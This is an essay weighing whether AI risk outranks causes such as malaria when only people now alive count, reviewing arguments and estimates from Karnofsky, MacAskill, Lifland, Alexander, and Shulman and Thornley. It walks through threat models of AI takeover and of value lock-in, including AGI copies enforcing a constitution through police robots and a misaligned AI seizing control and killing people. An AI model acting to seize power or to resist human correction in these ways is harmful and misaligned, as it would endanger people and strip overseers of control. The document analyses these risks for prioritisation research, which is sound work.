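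Speed explains why people who fear AI should prepare before they can see exactly what is coming. This argument doesn't depend on the far future, but it doesn't show that AI should take priority over malaria, which is killing children this year.

Karnofsky also did not think the size of the future settled how Open Philanthropy should spend its money. He said a "hardcore utilitarian" might want it to put everything into whichever cause scored best on a single measure, but he thought the burden of proof was on that person. Work on risks to humanity's future felt "weird" to him, partly because it was hard to tell whether it was succeeding, and he was not willing to give up large improvements in the lives of farm animals to fund a little more of it.

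Karnofsky took leave from Open Philanthropy in March 2023 and joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025. His wife, Daniela Amodei, is Anthropic's president and co-founder, and he has a large financial stake in its success, so his case for working there deserves some caution. He made that case in July 2025 in 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of amazing opportunities to make AI safer*, where he also estimated about a 50% chance that things go well even if people stay reckless. He said he cares most about preventing AIs or malicious humans from gaining more power than the rest of the world combined. That would threaten people alive today as much as anyone.

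Karnofsky still appeals to the far future, but with much less confidence that anyone can improve it. He said many listeners would go into AI to improve the next "several billion-plus years", and that anyone sure they are succeeding is wrong. Alignment research might give people a false sense of security, or help a tyrant keep control of powerful AI. Wiblin suggested that good projects might have a 60 percent chance of helping and a 40 percent chance of doing harm over the next 20 to 50 years. Karnofsky thought this more reasonable for people with modest aims, but added that those who want a small, reliable benefit should perhaps work on global poverty or farm animals. He thought the odds over billions of years were worse than 51 to 49.

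If the possible good and harm are equally large, 60 to 40 odds in favor of good give an average gain of 20 percent of the amount at stake, and 51 to 49 odds give 2 percent. A far future containing trillions of people could still outweigh everything else after that reduction, unless the odds are much closer to even. Karnofsky doesn't make this calculation. He thinks AI is probably the most important thing to work on, though not "by orders and orders of magnitude". He wouldn't tell someone with an incredible opportunity to help the poor to drop it for a mediocre job in AI.

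In 2022, Karnofsky praised work on poverty for the evidence behind it. In 2025, he listed 39 AI projects that he wanted people to take on, and said that researchers could now often tell whether they had solved a problem. This makes the choice between AI work and bed nets closer, even without counting the benefits to future generations.

Karnofsky led the development of the new version of Anthropic's safety policy and wrote about it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* in February 2026. He remarked that AI helping novices to make chemical and biological weapons was not in the "maximal-stakes category" that he expected his readers to care about most. Such weapons could kill millions of people now alive. He didn't say whether the category depends on how many people a danger could kill or on how long its effects would last.

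## What We Owe the Future: AI as a way to fix values for good

By 2025 Karnofsky doubted that anyone could predict how their work on AI would affect the next few billion years. MacAskill wrote What We Owe the Future partly to show that people can sometimes have effects that last that long. He thinks advanced AI may be an unusual chance to do so, because whoever controls it could stop the world's values from ever changing again.

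### Significance, persistence and contingency

*The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework* (MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder, 2022) measures the long-term importance of an action by multiplying three properties of its result. Significance is the average value the result adds per year. Persistence is how long the result lasts. Contingency is the share of that value that would not have existed without the action, so it is close to zero if the same result would soon have happened anyway.

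Suppose, with invented figures, that a campaign gets every country to ban a form of forced labor in 2030. Without the campaign, governments would ban it in 2130. The ban adds 10 units of value a year and lasts 10,000 years. The campaign is responsible for only the first 100 of those years, so contingency is 1 percent.

Now suppose that in 2080 somebody uses AI to make the laws then in force permanent. Without the campaign, forced labor would still have been legal in 2080 and would have stayed legal, so the campaign is responsible for all 10,000 years in which it is banned.

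| | No lock-in | Laws fixed in 2080 |
|---|---|---|
| Significance (units a year) | 10 | 10 |
| Persistence (years) | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Contingency | 1% | 100% |
| Long-term value of the campaign | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| Value of the campaign up to 2110 | 800 | 800 |

Lock-in makes the campaign a hundred times as valuable in the long term. Lock-in makes no difference to anyone who dies before 2110, because without the campaign, forced labor would have been legal for the rest of their lives whether or not lock-in occurred.

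MacAskill's main historical example is the abolition of slavery. He thinks it depended heavily on a few determined campaigners, since it cost Britain a lot of money. In the *End Notes* to What We Owe the Future, he imagines rerunning history a hundred times. He thinks it more likely than not that in between ten and ninety of the reruns, at least 1 percent of people would still be enslaved when the world reached today's level of technology. In his review of the book on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander agreed that the campaigners ended slavery sooner but wasn't sure that it would otherwise have lasted until now.

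Kelsey Piper, reviewing the book for the magazine Asterisk, pointed out that abolition is justified mostly by what it did for people already enslaved and for their children and grandchildren. An abolitionist in 1790 didn't need to consider people thousands of years in the future to make the case for it.

### Why values used to change

The chapter on value lock-in begins in ancient China, where Confucians, Legalists, Daoists and Mohists competed to influence the country's rulers. The Qin dynasty favored Legalist ideas, burned books and executed scholars. It soon fell, but Confucians did not gain power right away. One of them, Master Yuan Gu, is said to have told the empress dowager that a Daoist classic was fit only for servants, and she had him locked in a pen to fight a boar. In the first century BC, Confucians won high office in large numbers, and their ideas shaped Chinese government for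 most of the next two thousand years.

MacAskill concludes from this that values can be easy to influence at first and very hard to change later. He compares society to molten glass, which people can shape until it cools. *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022), a philosopher's post on the blog Crooked Timber, calls this pattern contentious, along with MacAskill's claims that society is fairly malleable now and that people can shape its future values.

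The historical evidence is mixed. An earlier draft of the book cited economists who trace present-day harms to events such as the slave trade. After other researchers criticized their methods, MacAskill commissioned a review of some key papers, then left the economists' findings out because he was no longer confident in them. The book's *Supplementary Materials* describe a review of seven such papers, which found moderate evidence overall that events can affect people's descendants several generations later, a tiny span compared with a billion years.

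MacAskill, like Karnofsky, starts his explanation of why nobody has yet managed to stop change with the fact that rulers die. Societies also conquer one another, lose people to one another through migration, and grow at different rates, so the values that do best in one century may lose in the next. He thinks AI could remove both obstacles.

### How AI could stop the change

He mostly discusses AGI, though he adds in the endnotes that several narrower systems might together have the same effect. His argument has four steps:

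1. Software can outlast any machine it runs on, because people can copy it exactly. A version of the video game Pong that Atari released in 1977 is still available online. An AGI could move from one computer to the next in the same way, with its goals intact.
2. Rulers could therefore pass their goals to something that never ages. They might train AGI agents to share those goals, write the goals directly into an AGI, or upload their own minds.
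3. AGI might speed up technological progress so much that whoever had it first could overpower everyone else. There would then be no rival societies to force a change.
4. With no deaths at the top and no competition from outside, the ruling values could last as long as civilization does.

For the details, MacAskill relies on a report by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, *AGI and Lock-in* (2023). They argue that AGI could perfectly preserve detailed descriptions of many different values, and that institutions run by AGI could pursue those values for millions, and plausibly trillions, of years.

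MacAskill explains how this might work in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay for the research organization Forethought. In his example, a world government wants its constitution to last forever. It trains an AGI to understand the constitution and want to enforce it, then puts it in charge of police and military robots. The government stores copies of the AGI in many places so no single attack can destroy them all. From time to time, it restarts the original copy to check that the newer ones still have the right goals. MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to ask them what the US Constitution means.

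He also imagines Stalin uploading his mind, or training an AI to imitate him closely, and then filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. An AI that had taken control for its own purposes could use the same methods.

In the endnotes, MacAskill puts the chance of lock-in above 80 percent if civilization lasts long enough, and above 10 percent this century. These figures include the lock-in of good values as well as bad ones, and cases where several value systems survive side by side.

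To lock in human values, the world government in MacAskill's example has to give its AGI exactly the goals it wants. Nobody yet knows how to do this, and Ord thought it was far beyond current methods. If the government failed, it would have built an extremely powerful system that enforced goals nobody chose. Karnofsky's worry that alignment research could help a tyrant applies here, because that research could show such a government how to set its AGI's goals.

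### AI takeover as a change of civilization

MacAskill discusses AI takeover in his chapter on lock-in, before the chapter on extinction. He writes that people often group takeover with risks of human extinction, which he calls "a mistake." One reason is that a takeover might leave people alive. The other is that even if it killed everyone, the AI systems would carry on building, learning and perhaps spreading through space, so there would still be a civilization, though not a human one. For him, the question in the transition to advanced AI is "not whether civilisation continues but which civilisation continues."

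MacAskill put the risk that civilization ends this century at between 0.1 and 1 percent. That figure excluded the possibility that misaligned AI takes control, which he put at around 3 percent. He was much more worried that people would lock in bad human values.

In the book, MacAskill calls the value of a civilization of AI systems an open question. In an endnote, he considers a society of AI systems that reflect, reason morally and remain willing to change their minds. He says he feels "clueless" about whether this would turn out better or worse than a world tied to human values.

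Eli Lifland, a forecaster, was much less uncertain in his review, *My take on What We Owe the Future* (2022). He thought that more than 90 percent of misaligned takeovers would either kill everyone or be about as bad for humanity's potential. He gave the resulting civilization at least a 95 percent chance of being bad, because an AI could have a vast range of goals and most of them would lead to a world with almost nothing people value.

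MacAskill's classification makes sense if the question is what will fill the universe. An asteroid that killed every human might leave the Earth without a civilization for millions of years, while an AI that killed them all might start building one the next day. But this difference doesn't matter to the people who die, so someone who wants to protect people now alive should group a takeover that kills everyone with asteroids and engineered plagues, and treat a takeover that leaves people alive as a separate problem.

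### What lock-in would cost people now alive

If the far future has no weight, persistence beyond a century or so adds nothing, and MacAskill's measure loses the factor that made lock-in so important. Lock-in alone may not be harmful. For example, a pensioner in Norway might never notice if an AI permanently enforced the country's present laws.

Any tyranny would be terrible for people now alive, but they have their own reason to fear one that cannot end. When Stalin died in March 1953, his successors released more than a million prisoners within months. If copies of him had been running the country, those prisoners could not have hoped that his death would free them.

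People alive today might also suffer more than later generations. MacAskill suggests that a dictator with advanced AI could design new people, or new digital minds, who sincerely supported the regime, and would not need to spy on them. But people already alive would remember elections and might want them back, so the regime would have to watch them, frighten them or alter their minds.

Whether tyranny or takeover is the greater concern depends on how much of the future counts. MacAskill puts the chance of lock-in at 10 percent and of takeover at 3 percent. If a quarter of lock-ins are tyrannies and half of takeovers kill everyone, people now alive face a 2.5 percent chance of tyranny and a 1.5 percent chance of being killed. If tyranny halves the value of each remaining year, they lose on average 1.25 percent of the value of the rest of their lives to tyranny and 1.5 percent to being killed.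 If instead half of lock-ins are tyrannies and a quarter of takeovers kill everyone, the average loss from tyranny is more than three times the loss from being killed. These shares are invented, but they show that someone who cares only about people now alive need not share MacAskill's greater concern about bad human values.

Some of his advice is also poorly suited to protecting people in the near term. In 2022 he felt more positive about building up money and a movement of careful people, ready to act in a few decades, than about working immediately on policies that would matter only if AGI came soon. Waiting might be wise if the aim is to improve the next million years and nobody yet knows how, but if AGI arrives in 2035, waiting does nothing for the people alive then.

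Under the removal test, MacAskill still supports the claim that a takeover is possible, and he spends more time than Ord on the danger of human tyrants with obedient AI. He explains less fully than Karnofsky does in his 2022 essay why a takeover would be very bad for people alive today, because he is mainly interested in the quality of the civilization that follows.

### The dispute over the book's emphasis

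Piper, one of the book's sharpest critics, wrote that she agreed with 99 percent of its worldview but found MacAskill's priorities eccentric even within effective altruism. Most longtermists who worked on AI feared that developers would fail to give AI the goals they intended. MacAskill thought it more likely that developers would succeed, and would choose goals based on the narrow values of the early twenty-first century.

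Piper showed why this matters in practice. If people can't control what AI systems want, teaching people better values won't improve the systems' values, so the urgent task is to learn how to control them. Improving human values comes first if people can control AI but have bad values. She also thought that without lock-in there was little longtermist case for changing people's values at all, since later generations could change them again. She found MacAskill's practical suggestions, such as voting and being a "moral weirdo", disappointingly thin. She wrote that most longtermists were scared and that the book didn't convey this.

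Lifland objected most strongly to the 3 percent estimate. He put his own figures into Carlsmith's six steps and got about 35 percent by 2100.

| Step | Carlsmith, by 2070 | Lifland, by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| People can afford to build AI that plans and can gain power. | 65% | 80% |
| They have strong incentives to build it. | 80% | 85% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than dangerous ones that look attractive. | 40% | 75% |
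| Some systems seek power and cause more than $1 trillion of damage. | 65% | 90% |
| They permanently disempower humanity. | 40% | 80% |
| This is an existential catastrophe. | 95% | 95% |
| All six | 5% | 35% |

They agree about the value judgment in the last step. Lifland's total is seven times higher mainly because he thinks AI is harder to make safe and humanity is less likely to recover once powerful systems start to misbehave. He admitted that further thought might move his estimate anywhere between 10 and 90 percent. Samotsvety, a forecasting group he belonged to, had a combined estimate of 25 percent.

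Much of Lifland's disagreement with MacAskill is about timing. MacAskill thought economic stagnation was the most likely course for this century, with a 35 percent chance, and gave much faster growth a 30 percent chance. Lifland inferred that MacAskill saw only about a 33 percent chance of AI transforming the world by 2100. Lifland himself put that chance at 80 percent and the chance of stagnation at 5 percent.

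Dividing each person's takeover risk by his chance of transformative AI separates their disagreement about timing from their disagreement about danger. MacAskill's figures imply a takeover risk of about 9 percent if such AI arrives (3 out of 33), and Lifland's imply about 44 percent (35 out of 80). If MacAskill had accepted Lifland's view of timing but kept his own view of the danger, his overall estimate would have risen from 3 percent to about 7 percent.

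In the endnote that contains the 3 percent, MacAskill also explains why he put his emphasis elsewhere. Ord thought that if humanity avoided disaster for the next few centuries, it had roughly an even chance of getting close to the best future it could feasibly achieve, which makes survival most of the task. MacAskill expected the future of a surviving civilization to be worth less than 1 percent of that best future, so improving it could achieve over a hundred times more than ensuring survival, although he admitted that it was often less clear how to do so.

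Lifland worried that the emphasis would mislead newcomers. They might join effective altruism because of the book and then feel tricked when they found that most members considered AI the biggest long-term risk. He recommended giving talented students The Precipice instead.

Alexander asked more broadly why the book needed longtermism. He had read forecasts that gave AI a 10 percent chance of transforming the world by 2031 and 50 percent by 2052. He told readers under about 50 that unaligned AI "might kill you and everyone you know", and he thought this was a much stronger pitch than asking people to care about their descendants in the year 30,000. He also rejected the book's arguments that creating happy people is good in itself, but still worried about AI.

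Alexander thought that longtermists and everyone else would rarely disagree about what to do. He reasoned that MacAskill must believe they sometimes do, or there would be little point in writing a book to promote longtermism, but he couldn't find a clear example in it. Lifland had argued elsewhere that people need longtermism to put extinction risks firmly ahead of other causes. Alexander said that even Lifland's calculation without longtermism had put AI risk first, with animal welfare the only close competitor.

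### Hanson's two kinds of lock-in

Robin Hanson, who objected to Karnofsky's version of lock-in because he thought competition would keep the world changing, reviewed the book on his blog, Overcoming Bias, the day it came out. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, he argued that MacAskill had mixed up two processes. In one, an immortal power takes over the world and imposes its values forever. In the other, nobody takes over, but many societies compete for so long that the fittest values win and then stop changing.

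Hanson thought MacAskill's most dramatic claims needed a takeover, and that immortality was far from enough to produce one. Until recently, biologists thought individual bacteria were immortal, yet bacteria compete constantly. Immortality doesn't keep values stable either. Cities, clubs and nations can survive for centuries while their values change completely, and software goes wrong over time even though it can be kept indefinitely. Hanson thought the only scenario in the book that might lead to a takeover was Bostrom's, in which one AI quickly becomes more capable than all of humanity, and he had long doubted it would happen. Even a power that ruled the Earth would face competition from aliens in roughly a billion years, so he didn't think "forever" was at stake.

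MacAskill's 2025 essay answers part of this. An AI government could restart its original version and correct any drift, whereas a city can't consult an exact copy of its founders. That might keep values stable inside a society, but it wouldn't protect the society from its rivals. For that, MacAskill relies on either a single dominant power or settlements in space that are much easier to defend than to attack, both of which Karnofsky had also raised. When MacAskill summarized the essay on LessWrong, in *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better*, a commenter objected that societies that fixed their values would lose to those that could still change. This is close to Hanson's point, and whether it is right depends on how well a society with fixed values can defend itself.

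Hanson also worried about MacAskill's proposed solution. MacAskill favors a Long Reflection like Ord's, perhaps lasting centuries, with many different cultures experimenting in the meantime. To protect this variety, he suggests international rules that would stop any one country from becoming too populous, much as antitrust law stops one company from dominating a market. Hanson replied that a central authority strong enough to enforce such rules might itself take over. MacAskill had noticed a version of this problem, the "lock-in paradox", in which people may have to lock in some institutions to prevent a much more thorough lock-in of values. But Hanson is right that recognizing the paradox doesn't make the authority safe.

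People who care only about those now alive can ignore aliens and any drift in values that takes centuries. Hanson's doubt that any single power could take over the world matters much more to them. So does his warning about the proposed remedy, a world authority, because if it became oppressive, people alive now would be the first to suffer.

### Surviving and flourishing

Since the book, MacAskill has focused more on AI and less on extinction. *Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025), a series of essays partly written with Fin Moorhouse, divides the task of improving the future into "Surviving" and "Flourishing". Surviving means avoiding a near-total loss of value this century, whether through extinction or permanent disempowerment. Flourishing is how good the future will be if humanity survives, measured as a share of the best feasible future.

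He illustrates this with figures close to his own views, an 80 percent chance of surviving and a surviving future worth 10 percent of the best. The expected value of the future is then 80 percent of 10, or 8 percent of the best. Removing all the risk to survival would raise this to 10 percent, a gain of 2 points. Making sure that any surviving future was the best one would raise it to 80 percent, a gain of 72 points, or 36 times as much. Improving the surviving future from 10 percent to just 12.5 percent of the best would be worth as much as removing all the risk to survival.

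This compares how much there is to gain, but not how easily anyone could gain it. MacAskill considers this the strongest argument against his approach, and claims only that the two kinds of work deserve roughly similar priority.

*Persistent Path-Dependence* also argues that another civilization might replace ours if humans went extinct. If most other mammals survived, it puts the chance that another species would eventually build a civilization at better than even. If none did, there is still a roughly even chance that aliens would settle our part of the universe. If both chances were exactly one half, the chance that somebody would replace us would be three in four. If the replacements were just as good as humans, preventing extinction would then be worth only a quarter of what it would be worth if nobody could replace us.

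MacAskill makes a similar argument about AI takeover. Someone who thinks nobody can predict which kinds of civilization will turn out better has no long-term reason to prevent a takeover, because an AI civilization would probably replace ours. They would have such a reason only if they judged that the AI's civilization would be worse. MacAskill suspects most readers will make that judgment, but he doesn't see why they should then refuse to judge whether a future dominated by the United States would be better or worse than one dominated by China.

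MacAskill now thinks that lock-in this century is considerably more likely than extinction, either because AI enforces the rules of some institution or because whoever first claims a star system can hold it indefinitely. He expects events this century to remove about a third of the uncertainty about how good the long-term future will be, mostly for reasons other than extinction or AI takeover. In the LessWrong summary, he put the chance that AI would begin an explosive acceleration in its own progress within ten years at more than one in three. He used to be happy to build up resources for later decades, but his work now concentrates much more on AI, as Rob Wiblin remarked when interviewing him for 80,000 Hours.

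The earlier date brings most of these dangers within the lifetimes of people now alive, but the case for prioritizing flourishing over survival depends even more on the far future than the book's argument did. MacAskill thinks a world like ours without its worst problems, where everyone had plenty, might still be worth only a tiny fraction of the best possible future. A woman who is 30 today would be delighted to live in that world, so she has a great deal to lose if humanity doesn't survive and almost nothing to gain from improvements beyond it. MacAskill accepts something close to this, writing that special obligations to people in the present generally favor work on survival. He also writes that most people already care far more about near-term catastrophe than about long-term flourishing, which is one reason he considers flourishing neglected.

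She could still support some of what he proposes, though rules for dividing up star systems would do very little for her. In the last main essay of the series, *How to Make the Future Better*, he suggests ways to prevent dictatorship after AGI and to slow down an explosion in AI capabilities. Both would protect her. His more recent proposal that a coalition of democracies should build superintelligence would too, if that is safer than leaving the job to one country or company.

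Rights for digital minds, which feature more in the new essays than in the book, are harder to judge. MacAskill expects that most of the beings people create after AGI will be AI systems. Like Karnofsky's digital people, none of them exists today, but they might live alongside her.

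## Whether the danger to people now alive is reason enough

Ord, Karnofsky and MacAskill all thought AI could harm people now alive, but none of them worked out whether that harm would be enough to put AI ahead of other causes. In 2022 several other writers close to effective altruism argued that it would be. If AI might kill everyone within a few decades, people have reason to worry about it whatever they believe about the distant future.

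### The case without longtermism

Scott Alexander made the argument in *“Long-Termism” vs. “Existential Risk”* (2022), a few months before he reviewed MacAskill's book. He thought it was the stronger pitch and that it also led to a better discussion. People who hear that AI might soon kill them ask whether that is true, which is the question he wanted them to ask, while people who first hear about the year 30,000 tend to argue about whether anyone can affect it.

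Neel Nanda, who later worked on one of the shutdown experiments at Google DeepMind, argued the same year that a 1 percent chance of catastrophe from AI was enough to justify working on the problem, whatever one thinks about future generations. A 23-year-old in Britain, writing under a pseudonym, estimated his own risk by combining forecasts of when AGI might arrive with a 7.9 percent chance of catastrophe if it did, a figure he took from Carlsmith's report. He estimated that over the next 30 years he had about a 3.7 percent chance of dying because of AI and a 5.3 percent chance of dying from anything else, so if he died in that period, there was a 41 percent chance that AI would be the reason.

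A commenter objected that the 41 percent was misleading. Few people die young, so any cause that kills the young looks large as a share of their deaths. The same method could make buses look more alarming than Alzheimer's disease. The 3.7 percent is the better guide, and it is still high for a single danger. But the writer admitted that this risk gave him no selfish reason to work on AI safety, since one person's work would hardly change his own chances. He also did not claim that AI was the top priority for someone who cared only about people now alive, though he expected it would be for anyone who valued the long-term future at even two to ten times the present.

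In a reply beneath Alexander's post, MacAskill agreed that a sane world would do far more to prevent global catastrophes even if everyone cared only about the next 20 years. But he preferred to promote the goal he really had. If campaigners tell people to give up meat for their health, some may switch from beef to chicken, which doesn't help chickens. Similarly, someone who joined the cause out of fear for their own life might leave if AI progress slowed, or might take no interest in the lock-in of bad values.

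### How many people a takeover might kill

The expected number of deaths is the chance of a takeover, times the share of people it would kill, times about eight billion. Ord's 1 in 10 can serve as a rough figure for the chance of a takeover, though he was estimating the chance of an existential catastrophe within a century.

Researchers disagree about the share of people an AI takeover would kill. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt expects it to kill a large fraction of humanity but thinks extinction is unlikely. He mentions average death tolls of 25 percent and 90 percent to illustrate how much people's views might differ, without adopting either. John-Clark Levin thinks a takeover would probably kill either relatively few people or everyone, with an average death toll of around 89 percent.

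An AI might spare people because keeping the Earth fit to live on could delay its expansion into space by only a month or so. But it might kill billions of people in the fight for control, or ruin their habitat by building factories as fast as it could. The table uses both of Greenblatt's illustrative figures and adds MacAskill's 3 percent chance of takeover for comparison.

| Chance of takeover | Average share of people killed | Deaths to expect, on average |
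|---|---|---|
| 10% (Ord) | 90% | 720 million |
| 10% | 25% | 200 million |
| 3% (MacAskill) | 90% | 216 million |
| 3% | 25% | 60 million |

Even the lowest figure is about the number of people who now die each year from all causes. A takeover that left people comfortable would add nothing to these totals, although some of the people living under it would lose something they cared about.

The figures could be lower still. In *AI Reference Classes*, Freitas-Groff (2023) used broad comparisons, such as the effects of human intelligence on the world and the rise of corporations, rather than detailed stories about AI. Different ways of combining them gave average chances of human extinction from AGI by 2070 of between 0.03 and 4 percent. With eight billion people, that is 2.4 million to 320 million expected deaths. The same comparisons gave an average chance of 16 to 26 percent that AGI would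 control the resources that humans control now. If these estimates are roughly right, AGI is at least four times as likely to gain that control as to kill everyone.

### What it costs to lower the risk

To choose between AI safety and bed nets, a donor also needs to know how much risk the money would remove.

Suppose a project would cut the chance that AI kills everyone by one percentage point. With a world population of 7.8 billion, as in 2021, it would save 78 million lives on average. If health charities can save a life for $3,000, saving that many would cost them $234 billion, so the project saves more lives per dollar if it costs less than that. If it instead cuts the chance of an AI takeover by one point, and a takeover would kill a quarter of humanity, it has to cost less than about $59 billion.

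Alexander did the same calculation on a smaller scale. Cutting the risk by one in a million would save 7,000 lives, and saving that many through a good health charity would cost about $30 million. He doubted that anyone would have to choose between the two in practice, because nobody can measure so small a change and $30 million ought to reduce the risk by far more.

Eli Lifland, the forecaster who had objected to MacAskill's 3 percent, disagreed in August 2022. A day's work by an AI safety researcher must change the risk by some minute amount, and somebody has to decide whether to pay for it. He also did not find it obvious that $30 million would reduce the risk by much more than one in a million. At that rate, $3 billion would reduce it by one in ten thousand. A proposed fund for reducing existential risk was meant to achieve the same reduction for between $100 million and $1 billion, which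 at the upper figure is only three times as cost-effective.

Lifland then compared several uses of money, counting only people now alive.

| Use of the money | Cost of saving a life |
|---|---|
| Reducing the risk from AI | $375 |
| Improving animal welfare (in equivalent human lives) | $450 |
| Preventing engineered pandemics | $1,000 |
| Preventing nuclear war | $1,250 |
| Global health, such as bed nets | $4,500 |

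Reducing the risk from AI comes first, at a twelfth of the cost of saving a life with bed nets. But Lifland thought the comparison was too close to call because the estimates were so rough. For pandemics, he started from a paper whose figures implied a cost of about $104,000 per life saved. The paper called its estimate conservative, so he used a cost about a hundred times lower.

His AI figure relied on an estimate that the careers organization 80,000 Hours had made several years earlier, that another $100 million a year would reduce the risk from AI by 1 percent. Lifland supposed that the spending would last 30 years and cost $3 billion. He took "1 percent" to mean a hundredth of Ord's 10 percent, or a tenth of a percentage point. That would save eight million lives on average, at $375 each. Small changes to these assumptions make a big difference:

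| Change to Lifland's assumptions | Cost of saving a life |
|---|---|
| None | $375 |
| The money cuts the risk by a whole percentage point. | $37.50 |
| The risk is 3 percent instead of 10. | $1,250 |
| A catastrophe kills a quarter of humanity on average. | $1,500 |
| The money achieves a tenth as much. | $3,750 |
| It achieves a tenth as much, and a catastrophe kills a quarter. | $15,000 |

Bed nets save a life for less money only on the last line, but that line is not far-fetched. One commenter argued that donors would soon spend tens of billions of dollars on existential risk, and that an extra dollar would then probably do 10 to 100 times less good than the early ones. That alone would raise the cost to between $3,750 and $37,500 a life. People have far less to go on in estimating how much of the risk a billion dollars would remove than in judging whether the risk is 3 or 10 percent.

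Counting only people now alive also narrows the gap between AI and lesser disasters. A nuclear war that killed five billion people would then be more than half as bad as extinction, even if the survivors rebuilt everything within a century. Lifland's figures for AI and nuclear war differ by a factor of about three, well within his margin of error. Ord thought AI was a hundred times more likely than nuclear war to destroy humanity's potential, so AI is a far greater concern for someone who cares mainly about that potential.

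Lifland concluded that putting AI firmly ahead of other causes might require giving some weight to future people. The commenter who expected later donations to do less good agreed, and suggested that future generations might have to count for at least 10 to 100 times as much as the present one. Lifland also thought it slightly dishonest to recruit people by telling them that the danger to themselves was reason enough, if the recruiters' priorities depended on something else.

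Alexander answered that hardly anyone sets priorities this way. Effective altruists were then spending more on global health than on AI and animal welfare combined, so they weren't following even the calculations that left out future people. A person choosing between saving everyone they love and giving chickens bigger cages won't decide by such a calculation. But he also said that his own longtermism came down to a feeling that human extinction would be extra bad, even compared with billions of deaths. Someone with that feeling cares about something besides the people who die, which Lifland thought the strong conclusion might require.

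Lifland seems to have the stronger argument on the narrow question of ranking. The danger to people now alive makes AI safety a reasonable choice for a donor, and perhaps the best one, but it doesn't show that giving to malaria charities is a mistake. When Karnofsky explained why he had left poverty work, he also appealed to a future that could last billions of years.

### What a government should pay

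Governments already pay far more than $4,500 to save a life, so a project that saves fewer lives per dollar than bed nets may still be good value by their standards. Shulman and Thornley use this fact to argue, without giving any weight to future generations, that the United States should spend much more on preventing catastrophes.

They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people. They calculate at least a 17 percent chance of one in the next hundred years, using Ord's estimates for AI and engineered pandemics and his 5 percent estimate for a full-scale nuclear war. If the risk is the same in every decade, that is about 1.85 percent per decade. The average American would then have about a 1 percent chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

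They next consider a package of measures, including better protective equipment, prototype vaccines, a network to detect new diseases in waterways and sewage, nuclear diplomacy and AI safety research. They expect the package to cost less than $400 billion over a decade and to reduce the chance of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. Since a catastrophe would kill at least five in every nine people, the package would save about 181,500 American lives on average.

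To put a price on those lives, they use the method US agencies apply to road safety and pollution. Economists find out how much people will pay for small reductions in their own risk of death, for instance from the extra wages workers demand for dangerous jobs. If 10,000 people would each pay $700 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $7 million to prevent one death on average. This is near the bottom of the range the US Department of Transportation uses. At $7 million each, 181,500 lives are worth $1.27 trillion.

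The benefits come later than the costs, so Shulman and Thornley reduce them by 7 percent a year for ten years, which leaves $646 billion. About 80 percent of this, or $517 billion, goes to Americans who are already alive. The package is therefore worth more than it costs, even counting only the benefits to them. Shulman and Thornley chose most of these figures to be cautious. If the package cuts the risk by 0.5 percentage points, which they think more likely, the benefits are over five times the cost. With a more typical value for a life and a lower discount rate as well, the benefits are over twenty times the cost.

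The weak point is again the estimate of how much risk the money removes. To support the figure of 0.1 percentage points, the authors ask readers to imagine many worlds like ours and agree that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one of every thousand. That seems plausible, but it isn't evidence. AI also accounts for only about $10 billion of the cost, and most of the rest is for preventing pandemics. On the paper's cautious figures, the AI spending would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of a global catastrophe by about 1 in 65,000.

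The same package looks much worse to a donor who could buy bed nets. Reducing the chance of losing five billion people by 0.1 percentage points saves five million lives worldwide, at $80,000 each. Even with the more hopeful reduction of 0.5 points, each life saved costs $16,000. An American taxpayer could reasonably support the package and still give to a malaria charity.

Shulman and Thornley also think longtermism would add little to what a democracy ought to spend to prevent catastrophes. If the loss of all future generations would be an overwhelming tragedy, almost any sacrifice now is worth making to reduce the risk even slightly. A government that believed this might raise taxes, cut pensions and medical care, and pay people to live in sealed underground colonies, and voters would remove it from office.

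They argue that such a government wouldn't make people much safer anyway, because the cheapest and most effective measures already pass an ordinary cost-benefit test. Further measures would also have less risk left to remove. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that an engineered disease escapes and a 10 percent chance that it then destroys civilization, for a total risk of 1 percent. Halving either chance lowers the total by half a percentage point, but then halving the other lowers it by only a quarter of a point.

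Some projects, such as refuges where a few survivors could wait out a disaster, would help later generations but do almost nothing for people now alive. The authors would let voters decide how much to spend on them. If each American were willing to pay $5 a year out of concern for the future, the government would have $1.65 billion a year for refuges.

Ord objected that caring about future generations doesn't have to lead to extreme sacrifices. People might think it especially wrong for their generation to be humanity's last, and be willing to make a large but limited effort to prevent that. One of the authors replied that a government can use cost-benefit analysis, but not this view, to work out how much to spend.

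The claim that expensive measures would add little safety is least convincing for AI. People now alive would lose a great deal if the most advanced systems were delayed by ten years, but the delay might reduce the risk more than any research a government could fund. A government that cared about the next thousand generations might insist on such a delay even if it failed a cost-benefit test.

### How shorter timelines change the sum

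Alexander relied on a forecast that gave AI an even chance of transforming the world by 2052. Expected dates have since moved earlier. Ord's median date for AI that could take over is now 2038. 80,000 Hours' *How AI could create the world's biggest problems* calls it "surprisingly plausible" that AI able to compete with people at almost all mental tasks will arrive within the next decade. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has suggested that a "country of geniuses in a data center" could arrive as early as the end of 2026, or perhaps a few years later.

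The earlier a takeover happens, the more years of life people now alive would lose. A woman who is 30 in 2026 and would otherwise die at 85 loses 43 years if AI kills her in 2038, 29 if it kills her in 2052, and none if the takeover happens in 2090, because she would already have died. One of Lifland's commenters pointed out that calculations like his exaggerate the danger to people now alive for this reason, since they apply a century's risk to all eight billion of them.

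As a rough calculation, suppose people now alive have 40 years left on average, and that one in forty of those still living dies each year. If a 10 percent risk of extinction is spread evenly over the next century, their expected loss is about 12 billion years of life in total. If the whole risk falls in the next twenty years, it is about 25 billion years.

Shorter timelines therefore roughly double what people now alive have at stake. That helps the case for AI safety, but the uncertainty about how much the money achieves is much larger, at tenfold or a hundredfold. A shorter timeline also leaves less time for the money to work. A grant that trains students for ten years does little good if AGI arrives in five. The field has also grown, to a few thousand people by 80,000 Hours' count, so an extra researcher may matter less now than when 80,000 Hours made the estimate Lifland used.

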